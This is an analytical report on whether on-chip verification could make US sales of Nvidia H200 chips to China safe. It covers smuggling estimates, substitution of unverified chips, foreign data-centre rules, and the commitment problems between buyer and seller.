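Even a feature that detects a forbidden use might do so too late. In a month, 10,000 H200s running at half speed can do enough computation to train a large model, which the buyer can then copy anywhere. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new model's military abilities within weeks. More frequent checks would shorten the delay cheaply, but officials would still have to act on the results.

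US officials' enforcement record is poor. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) recounts reports about Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed blacklisting the company for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others pressed the department to act. It blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on November 23, after the scandal had become public.

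Public trade data also gave officials general clues to smuggling. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping there. Part of that gap is unrelated to smuggling, since China records a server's original source and Taiwan records only its next stop. Many of the servers also contain no AI chips, but the average price of those passing through Malaysia and Indonesia, $350,000 to $450,000, looks like that of AI servers.

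The best reply is that on-chip evidence would make it harder to delay a response than a mismatch in trade figures does, because it would identify a particular chip on a particular date. An operating licence would go further, because a suspect chip would stop working unless someone decided to renew its licence. But this is the feature Chinese buyers are least likely to accept, and the Chip Security Act leaves it out.

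Washington and its companies have the most power over chips they have not yet delivered. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners in late 2026 to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. This hurt buyers who were waiting for servers but did not affect chips already in China. Punishing China would be harder. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to tighter controls, and the same fear could discourage it from punishing a large Chinese company over a missing chip.

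### The total-compute objection

Even if verification worked, and every chip sold to China stayed at its declared site and did only civilian work, many critics would still oppose the sale. They think a country's total computing power largely determines how fast its AI advances, whatever each chip is used for. On-chip verification doesn't address this objection, because every chip sold still adds to China's total.

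Anthropic argues that labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a lab with more chips tends to find improvements sooner and gain more from each one. As AI models do more of the research, a lab's lead helps it get further ahead. A Chinese lab could therefore use verified H200s only for legal research and still catch up with American labs faster. It could also move its routine work to the H200s to free its other chips.

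A lead of a few months can matter a lot. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it.

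Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain if they had fewer chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out this rivalry. But people in China also think chips are what the country lacks. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

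### How much the sales would add

Egan and Sanders of CNAS estimated that the January cap would let China buy computing power equal to nearly 900,000 H200s, counting AMD's MI325X chips as well as H200s. They said this was about twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026, and nearly as much as OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. If officials also approved the older H100 and every other chip the rule allows, the total would reach 2.3 million.

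Their figure for Chinese production, 390,000 H200-equivalents, is the average of two forecasts. One assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, would limit Huawei to 300,000 of its Ascend 910C chips. Huawei has since found a way around part of the shortage by using slower memory that Chinese factories can produce in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them a new model with this memory. Together they equal about 880,000 H100s, which have the same processing performance as H200s. On this estimate, the January cap would let China buy about as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year, instead of twice as much, but that would still double the supply.

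Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers could draw. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because nobody outside could count the chips. The central estimate is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

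Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another large Chinese site in the same region as Horinger, possibly used by ByteDance, and projects that the site will triple in size by late 2027.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger data centre, late 2026 | 81,000 | Cottier and Bye |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab data centre, late 2026 | 123,000 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese chip output in 2026, January estimate | 390,000 | CNAS |
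| H200s that BIS had approved for China | About 580,000 | Cameron |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's chip output in 2026, later estimate | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Maximum H200 and MI325X sales under the January cap | 890,000 | CNAS |
| Colossus 2 data centre, late 2026 | About 1.1 million | Cottier and Bye |
| Nvidia's chip output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |

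The 580,000 H200s that BIS approved would fill seven data centres the size of Horinger. They equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year but only 2.5 percent of Nvidia's. The sales therefore matter much more to China's total than to the American lead, and each side of the debate tends to cite the comparison that supports its case.

The seller's safety also depends on how many chips it sells. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. That number is plausible, since companies asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead would keep growing if exports stayed fixed while American computing power kept roughly tripling each year.

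Brookings, the Washington think tank, suggests that loosening the controls may be right if superintelligence is not imminent, because controls also have drawbacks, including lost markets, and badly designed ones have often backfired. Rhodium Group sees the same question at the centre of the dispute, namely whether AI that builds its own successors will give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the effects are gradual, half a million extra chips in China would be a modest commercial concession, but if the advantage is decisive, even a few months could matter enormously.

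Brookings' condition has become harder to rely on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a stake in the policy but also sees the work from inside. The extra computing power thus looks tolerable in small amounts but dangerous in large ones, and on-chip features do not limit the amount.

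### Huang's case for selling and Amodei's case against

Nvidia argues that refusing to sell is the greater danger because China will build its own chips if the ban stays, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to write software for Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue, a protected home market and thousands of engineers who find faults in its chips. Huawei could eventually sell the improved chips abroad. If Nvidia can sell, those developers keep using its CUDA software, and Washington can still threaten to cut them off. Jensen Huang has called the shift toward Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

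CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* lists night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption among the technologies for which strict American controls pushed buyers toward other suppliers, but it also accepts that selling to China helps China catch up. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that the United States should be able to get more of the most advanced chips than any other country. He therefore agrees with his critics that relative quantity matters, but disagrees with them about how much China can safely have.

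Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, says the United States should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He thinks chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and that blocking their sale may be the most important single step. He compares the argument for spreading American technology to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. In September 2026 he again asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. The two bans support each other because a ban on chips works only while China cannot make enough of its own.

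Amodei's case depends on timing. He expects China to remain several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and the critical period for powerful AI to fall within those years. If so, holding Huawei back in the 2030s would do little to make up for helping Chinese labs now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei supports working with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Someone who shares his view could welcome on-chip verification as part of a safety agreement and still reject it as a reason to sell more chips.

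### Do sales slow China's own chipmaking?

Nvidia's argument fails if Chinese chipmaking grows at the same pace whether or not Nvidia can sell to China. Most of the evidence about the next year or two supports this. Beijing set up its main programmes for the chip industry years before the export controls. Huawei also stockpiled foreign processors and memory during 2024 and 2025, although Chinese companies could buy the H20 without a licence for more than a year of that period.

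Huawei is also short of chips. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that the company had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. A company that sells everything it can make loses little when a rival enters the market. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's production, and H200 sales do not affect how much of that memory China can make.

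Beijing can also decide how dependent to become on imported chips. In January 2026 it discouraged companies from buying H200s but reportedly discussed exemptions for universities and research. Egan and Sanders observed that this approach kept demand for Huawei's chips growing and left Beijing free to cut off imports once it no longer needed them. If officials admit only the H200s that Huawei cannot replace, the sales fill a gap in China's supply without taking customers from Huawei. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

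Some evidence supports Nvidia's position. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia but to use them only for running its models. Developers who could buy enough H200s would have less reason to put up with Huawei's software and help improve it. Competition from Nvidia would also hurt Huawei more if its production ever exceeded demand, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortage to ease considerably by 2028.

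Chinese chips are improving. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX announced a chip that beat the H200 on some measures. The company chose those measures, and the result does not show that the chip can be supplied in large numbers.

Rhodium Group's scenarios can be used to test Nvidia's argument on its own terms. In them, Rhodium estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms, counting what those firms rent abroad as part of their total.

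| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter, with H200 licences withdrawn and smuggling curbed | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Nvidia is entirely right that looser controls would keep Chinese chipmaking slow and tighter ones would speed it up, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, but the gap in 2027 would be much wider under the tighter one. If American policy has little effect on Chinese chipmaking, the tighter policy gives the wider gap in every case. The looser scenario mostly concerns cloud rental, so it is little help in judging H200 sales alone, and neither scenario counts Nvidia's lost revenue or what happens after 2030. Still, on these figures, selling is not the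 safer choice this decade, even if the technology-dependence argument is correct.

### The rolling technical threshold

In a letter to Lutnick on August 25, 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, tried to satisfy both sides by proposing a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The threshold would limit the quality of the chips sold and China's total computing power, instead of checking what buyers do with each chip.

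Under the first limit, American companies could sell chips at most marginally better than the best one China can make on a commercial scale. BIS would compare them on processing performance, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, using a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese chipmaking. The limit would rise as China's chips improved, so Chinese buyers would always have a slightly better American chip available. Moolenaar objected to tying the limit to American chips, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's fourth-best chip to China, because American chips improve much faster than Chinese ones.

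The second limit would hold China's total to 10 percent of the American total, counting both the chips China makes and those it buys. BIS would judge each licence application by how much it added to China's total. Moolenaar wanted this to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", in which buyers make up for lower quality with quantity.

It is unclear whether the H200 would pass the first limit. The H200 is about a third faster than the Ascend 910C, China's best chip when Moolenaar wrote, and roughly twice as fast as the newer Ascend 950. The 910C relied on processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so a strict official might not count it as a chip China can make. Moolenaar also did not define "marginal".

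The second limit would probably block the sales altogether. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. China therefore has around 14 percent of the American total, which is already above the limit. China seemed to have more room under the limit in Moolenaar's letter, which cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, many with foreign parts.

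That difference shows the weakness of the plan, which is only as reliable as the count. Moolenaar's total also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025. But the count does not depend on the buyer's honesty, because satellites can photograph cooling towers without Beijing's consent. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can still show that China is far behind.

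Moolenaar did propose checking use when Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies. Customers could rent chips up to the same threshold, and the companies would screen them, log each job, and shut out military users and anyone attempting to train a leading model. An American company running the servers can see what a customer does and stop it at once, so cloud rental meets the conditions on detection and response far better than a chip in China could. But rented computing power still helps a Chinese lab advance, and Moolenaar's 10 percent limit does not count it.

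Washington could cap chip sales to China and use on-chip verification to watch for misuse of the chips it does sell. But a cap strict enough to satisfy the critics would leave Washington with few chips to offer in return for verification.

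## Moving sensitive work onto unverified chips

A buyer can keep every promise about its verified chips and still gain capacity for the work the seller fears. It can move harmless work onto the verified chips, which frees its older, unverified chips for sensitive work.

Suppose a buyer owns 100,000 unverified chips, all in use. Of these, 60,000 do sensitive work, such as training military models, and 40,000 run civilian services. The buyer then buys 100,000 verified chips of the same speed and moves the civilian services onto them. All 100,000 old chips can now do sensitive work, two-thirds more than before. The buyer has not broken any term of the sale, because the verified chips stay at the declared site, run the declared work and pass every check. Even an operating licence would not help, because the seller would have no reason to withhold it.

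| | Before the sale | After a sale without verification | After a sale with verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips needed for existing civilian services | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Most that can do sensitive work | 60,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 |

Verification does limit the damage here, since the buyer could otherwise have put 160,000 chips on sensitive work. But if the buyer gets only 20,000 chips, its sensitive capacity rises from 60,000 to 80,000 whether or not the new chips are verified, because each verified chip can take over civilian work and free an old chip for sensitive work. Verification starts to matter only after the buyer has run out of civilian work to move, which in this example happens at 40,000 chips. This is a problem for a seller who hopes to combine verification with a tight cap on sales, because verification helps least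 when the sale is small.

Sensitive work can move onto unverified chips even if the buyer doesn't plan to deceive anyone. If ByteDance fills a data centre with H200s, it needs fewer Huawei chips. Huawei cannot meet demand, so it will sell those chips to someone else, possibly a military contractor that ByteDance has never dealt with.

### When the effect is weak

The number of unverified chips a buyer has limits how much sensitive work it can do out of the seller's sight. A country with 5,000 unverified chips can free at most 5,000 for sensitive work by moving its other work onto verified chips, however many of those it buys.

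The ceiling is lower still if the buyer's old chips are slower. According to Epoch AI, the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing performance of an H100 but 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, against 4.8 for the H200. If the 40,000 old chips on civilian work are Ascend 950s answering users' questions, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the buyer would need about 33,000 H200s to replace them. The freed Ascends would match only about 20,000 H200s in training, which needs processing performance.

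The freed chips also have to work together if the buyer wants to train a large model. Chips scattered across many small data centres can run or fine-tune existing models, but they cannot easily share one large training run.

The example assumes that sensitive work was short of chips. If the buyer had always given that work priority, the work would already have had all the chips it could use, and freeing another 40,000 would change little. Experts disagreed over a similar question about an earlier deal between the United States and India.

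### India's uranium

In 2005 the United States agreed to open civilian nuclear trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's plan the following year put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under international inspection. Those 14 could use imported uranium. The other eight remained outside inspection, as did the reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

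Critics, including Zia Mian and colleagues in a 2006 report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, argued that imported fuel for the inspected reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs. India's mines were not producing enough uranium for all its needs. Operators of an uninspected power reactor can make weapon-grade plutonium by removing the fuel early. This uses several times as much uranium as normal running, so extra uranium would make it more practical. The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had already publicly recommended that India class as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel, and keep its own uranium for weapons.

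Ashley Tellis, who had advised the American negotiators, replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India had enough uranium in the ground for a much larger arsenal than it seemed to want, and that it was choosing to make less weapons plutonium than it could. He wrote that the uranium shortage came from slow mining and mainly hurt power stations.

The countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their usual rules in 2008, and India began importing nuclear fuel. Its power reactors, which had been running at about half capacity for lack of fuel, recovered within a few years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India's arsenal grew from 60–70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 over the same period without a similar deal, so India's growth is not strong evidence for the critics. India's weapons plutonium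 also seems to have come mostly from two research reactors near Mumbai, which need little uranium, and there is no clear public evidence that India used its uninspected power reactors for weapons work. The deal probably did free uranium, but a shortage of it does not seem to have limited the arsenal.

The critics' argument is stronger for chips, at least for the largest AI models, because Chinese developers are clearly short of them. A military project that needs a few hundred chips is closer to India's weapons programme, since the state can probably get that many whether or not Nvidia sells any. The United States also knew in 2008 which reactors India was keeping outside inspection, because India had named them, whereas nobody has a reliable list of China's unverified chips.

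### Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that Chinese companies had made AI chips with the combined processing performance of about 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the total, and Alibaba's chip unit was second with about 70,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these figures come from company reports, so they are more reliable than any published figures on smuggling. If Huawei adds the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects in 2026, the total will roughly double in a year.

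Not all unverified chips are useful for the work the seller fears. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. ChinaTalk puts the figure at 77 percent on paper. Epoch AI says Huawei designed the most common version of the Ascend 950 for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's request. That version's memory bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

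Huawei is strongest at making chips work together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips through fast links, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's equivalent. Software is a bigger obstacle than scale, but developers can reduce it with practice.

ChinaTalk estimates that China also has about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legally bought chips, mostly H20s, H800s and A800s. None of these chips was sold on condition of on-chip verification.

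### Smuggled chips

Three groups have published estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

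All three used simulations that draw thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity and report the spread of results. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a front company sets up a real cloud business in a third country, buys chips in bulk and sends some of them on. ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025.

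Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the same quantity in two ways. On the export side, it listed alleged cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. After discounting for false or exaggerated allegations, this gave 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by how much each one sells, and got 700,000.

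Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the first, prosecutors say employees of Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In the second, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

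The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. The estimates also change a lot as news comes out. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment. The cases that researchers can document shipment by shipment add up to far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

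Whether a state could move sensitive work onto unverified chips depends partly on whether they sit in large clusters. According to Epoch AI, one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Orders of these sizes are too small to train a leading model. But Erich Grunewald told Transformer that some shipments contain 10,000 chips and go straight into a data centre. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not repair such a cluster.

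### Rented chips

Foreign data centres are the largest source of unverified chips, but the number there is the least certain. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in these data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known projects, the biggest of which is ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported ones.

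Chinese companies seem able to use these chips for large training runs from China. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating with the chips, but during training they mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the engineers' distance from it hardly matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries to the United States because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home.

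China has about 1.8 million unverified H100-equivalents on its own territory, excluding rented chips, by ChinaTalk's figures. The 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved could free as many as a third of these for sensitive work by taking over their civilian work, if they were running that much of it. Such a sale may well be small enough that verification would make no difference to sensitive capacity. The seller cannot tell whether it is, because nobody outside China knows how its companies divide their chips between civilian and sensitive work.

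### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security had long been able to restrict rented computing power by attaching conditions to chip exports, but according to the Carnegie Endowment it had not used that authority. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, imposes such conditions on a large scale for the first time.

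An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, or companies from Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to only about 333 Blackwell B200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case.

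If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, the rule also requires its owner or operator to get the licence. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

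A Chinese company might try to stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips from each of many providers. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in February that such limits are vulnerable to this kind of splitting. BIS has partly anticipated the problem by applying the threshold to "linked data centers" as a group, which Morrison Foerster explains are sites networked to share work as one system. Sites that are not linked would struggle to train a large model together, but they could still run finished models for Chinese users, which would free up chips in China.

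The rule leaves a more obvious opening for substitution by exempting "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS exempted them on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. ByteDance's business depends on such systems, and it could run more of them on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and use the chips this frees in China to train models. BIS did not consider how chips freed by the exemption might be used.

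The rule applies to exports, so it does not cover Chinese customers who rent chips inside the United States. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services. Rented chips are still probably the easiest unverified source to police, because a cloud company can cut a customer off.

The Institute for Security and Technology says that companies that lose cloud access under tighter rental limits could turn to hardware they can own, which might add to smuggling. They might also want licensed H200s more. That would give Washington more bargaining power in a chips-for-verification trade, but it would also make it more likely that the H200s only replace the capacity the new rule took away.

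### Declarations, caps and inspections

The seller could ask the buyer to declare all its chips, verified or not. A full list would show how much civilian work the buyer could move to verified chips, and so how much unverified computing power a sale might free for sensitive work. But the list would be hard to check. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the difference is more than twice the number of H200s that BIS approved. China could leave a million chips off its declaration without contradicting any published estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the chips in China were among those it could not trace as precisely.

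A cap on total computing power, such as Moolenaar's 10 percent limit, deals with substitution more directly because it applies no matter which chip does which job. It still depends on the same uncertain count of the buyer's chips, though an error matters less if the cap is well below the level that worries the seller. The cap also has to include chips rented abroad, or the buyer will move its work there.

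The seller could instead require the buyer to retire one unverified chip for every verified chip it receives. In the example at the start of this section, exchanging 40,000 chips would leave 60,000 for sensitive work, the same as before the sale. The buyer would hand over its oldest and slowest chips first, so the exchange would have to be based on processing performance instead of the number of chips. Beijing would also have to give up Huawei chips for American ones, which goes against its own policy. It has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, which adds to the unverified stock.

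Inspecting data centres is the only one of these remedies that could show what the unverified chips are doing. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the buyer's declared work to see whether the results match, all without special features in the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a regime would be technically sufficient at the sites it covers, partly because inspectors could have a whole site shut down if they remained in doubt.

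Sites that on-chip verification doesn't cover are the hardest to monitor. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A buyer could put the 40,000 unverified chips it had freed into five buildings of 8,000 each, all under that limit. Training a single leading model across the five buildings would be difficult, but they would work well for running models the buyer had already trained or for developing a specialised military system.

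## Whether the buyer can rely on the offer

In a chips-for-verification trade, the seller's risk starts on delivery, when the buyer can disconnect the chips from the checking server or turn inspectors away and still keep the chips. The buyer's risk starts when it commits buildings, power contracts and years of engineering work to Nvidia's chips and software, because Washington can then stop further sales for reasons that have nothing to do with the buyer's conduct. Both sides would gain if both kept the deal, but neither can easily prove that it will, which economists call a commitment problem.

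The United States and India ran into this problem decades before their 2005 nuclear deal. In 1963 Washington agreed to supply enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that used heavy water the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that required buyers like India to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, and American deliveries to Tarapur ended a few years later. Washington thought India had broken its word, while India called its test peaceful and thought the new law had overridden a signed agreement.

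### What the seller can take back

A chip seller could stop future sales, end support for chips it has already sold, or disable those chips. Current American law and products allow some of these actions much more than others.

| What the seller withdraws | Possible now? | Effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Future sales | Yes, at any time | Expansion stops, but delivered chips keep working |
| Software updates and repairs | Partly | Chips keep working, but faults and new software become harder to handle |
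| The working of installed chips | No | The data centre stops |

BIS has very broad power over future sales. *Part 750*, its regulations on processing licences, makes every export licence "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". If chips are already on their way, BIS can order the carrier to return them or unload them at any port of call. It does not need to find a violation. When BIS amended the rule in 2011, it explained in *Export Administration Regulations* that it may also revoke a licence to prevent a sale in which the United States later acquires an interest, "including a foreign policy interest".

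A company gets more protection when BIS refuses it a licence than when BIS revokes one. Before refusing, BIS must tell the applicant in writing why it intends to do so and what changes might alter its decision. The applicant then has 20 days to reply and, once the refusal is final, 45 days to appeal. Part 750 sets out no such steps for a revocation. The courts offer little help either, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. The Chinese buyer has even less protection, because the licence belongs to Nvidia.

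A licence permits a sale but does not require it. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026 while its American licences were still valid, so even a perfectly reliable promise from Washington would not have guaranteed supply.

Support is harder to withdraw, though BIS has a precedent. In October 2022 it barred Americans from helping certain advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and American toolmakers soon pulled their engineers out of YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. BIS also allows some replacement parts and software updates under standing permissions called licence exceptions, which it can suspend or revoke under eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*.

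But an AI chip needs much less maintenance than a chipmaking machine. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a buyer with 10,000 H200s would lose about 225 over five years, which it could cover by ordering 3 percent more chips at the start. Losing software updates would do more harm, because new kinds of model often need new code. However, much of Nvidia's CUDA software is free to download, and the company could hardly keep it from China while publishing it for everyone else.

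BIS cannot switch off a delivered H200, because the chip has no operating licence that could expire. If BIS revoked every H200 export licence, the chips already in China would keep running. They would remain subject to American export rules, so passing them to another Chinese company could still be illegal, but BIS would have to find out about it. A false statement in the application voids a licence from the day BIS issued it and could expose the exporter to penalties, but it would not stop the chips either.

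Part 750 also frees a foreign buyer from any licence conditions it agreed to, once the same item can be exported without a licence. Suppose BIS licensed the sale of H200s on condition that they report their location, then took the H200 off the control list three years later because it was outdated. The buyer could stop reporting that day. To make the checks last, a seller would have to put them in a separate contract or an agreement between governments.

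### What the risk of losing access costs

Suppose a buyer plans to use a chip for five years, and at the end of each year there is a 20 percent chance that the seller will cut off access for good. The buyer is sure of the first year. It has an 80 percent chance of a second year, a 64 percent chance of a third, and so on. Its expected use is the sum of these chances:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 = 3.36 years

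With a 5 percent chance of a cut-off each year, the same calculation gives 4.52 years. The table also shows how this changes the cost of a chip that sells for $30,000.

| Yearly risk of a cut-off | Expected years of use | Chance of all five years | Cost per expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 5.00 | 100 percent | $6,000 |
| 5 percent | 4.52 | 81 percent | $6,600 |
| 20 percent | 3.36 | 41 percent | $8,900 |

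At a 20 percent risk, the chip is worth about a third less to the buyer than one it could rely on, before allowing for the cost of an idle data centre. A slower Huawei chip that Washington cannot interfere with may be the better purchase for Beijing.

The example fits rented computing power, or a chip with an operating licence. For an H200 bought outright, American officials can stop only the later purchases. Suppose a company plans to buy 20,000 chips a year for five years. The first batch would run for five years within that period, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 300,000 chip-years (one chip-year is one chip running for one year). If there is a 20 percent chance each year after the first that sales stop, but delivered chips keep working, the company can expect about 231,000 chip-years, or 77 percent of its plan. If a cut-off also disables the installed chips, it can expect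 about 172,000, or 57 percent, so an off-switch nearly doubles the expected loss.

Twenty percent does not look pessimistic for new sales, since the supply of permitted Nvidia chips to China stopped twice between April 2025 and November 2026, once by Washington's decision and once by Nvidia's. The risk for chips already installed is close to zero today, because nobody can stop them from running. A chips-for-verification trade that included operating licences would expose buyers to a risk that H200 buyers do not face now.

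The loss also depends on how the buyer plans to use the chips. A company that uses them to answer customers' questions gets some value from every batch, but a company building a cluster to train a large model may get little from two-fifths of the cluster.

### Why the seller wants to keep the power

A seller that could never revoke anything would have few ways to punish a buyer who moved chips to a military laboratory. Using the same numbers, suppose the seller can switch the chips off but does so only when it catches a buyer cheating, and that a cheating buyer has a 20 percent chance of being caught each year. An honest buyer then expects five years of use and a cheating buyer expects 3.36, a loss of 1.64 years.

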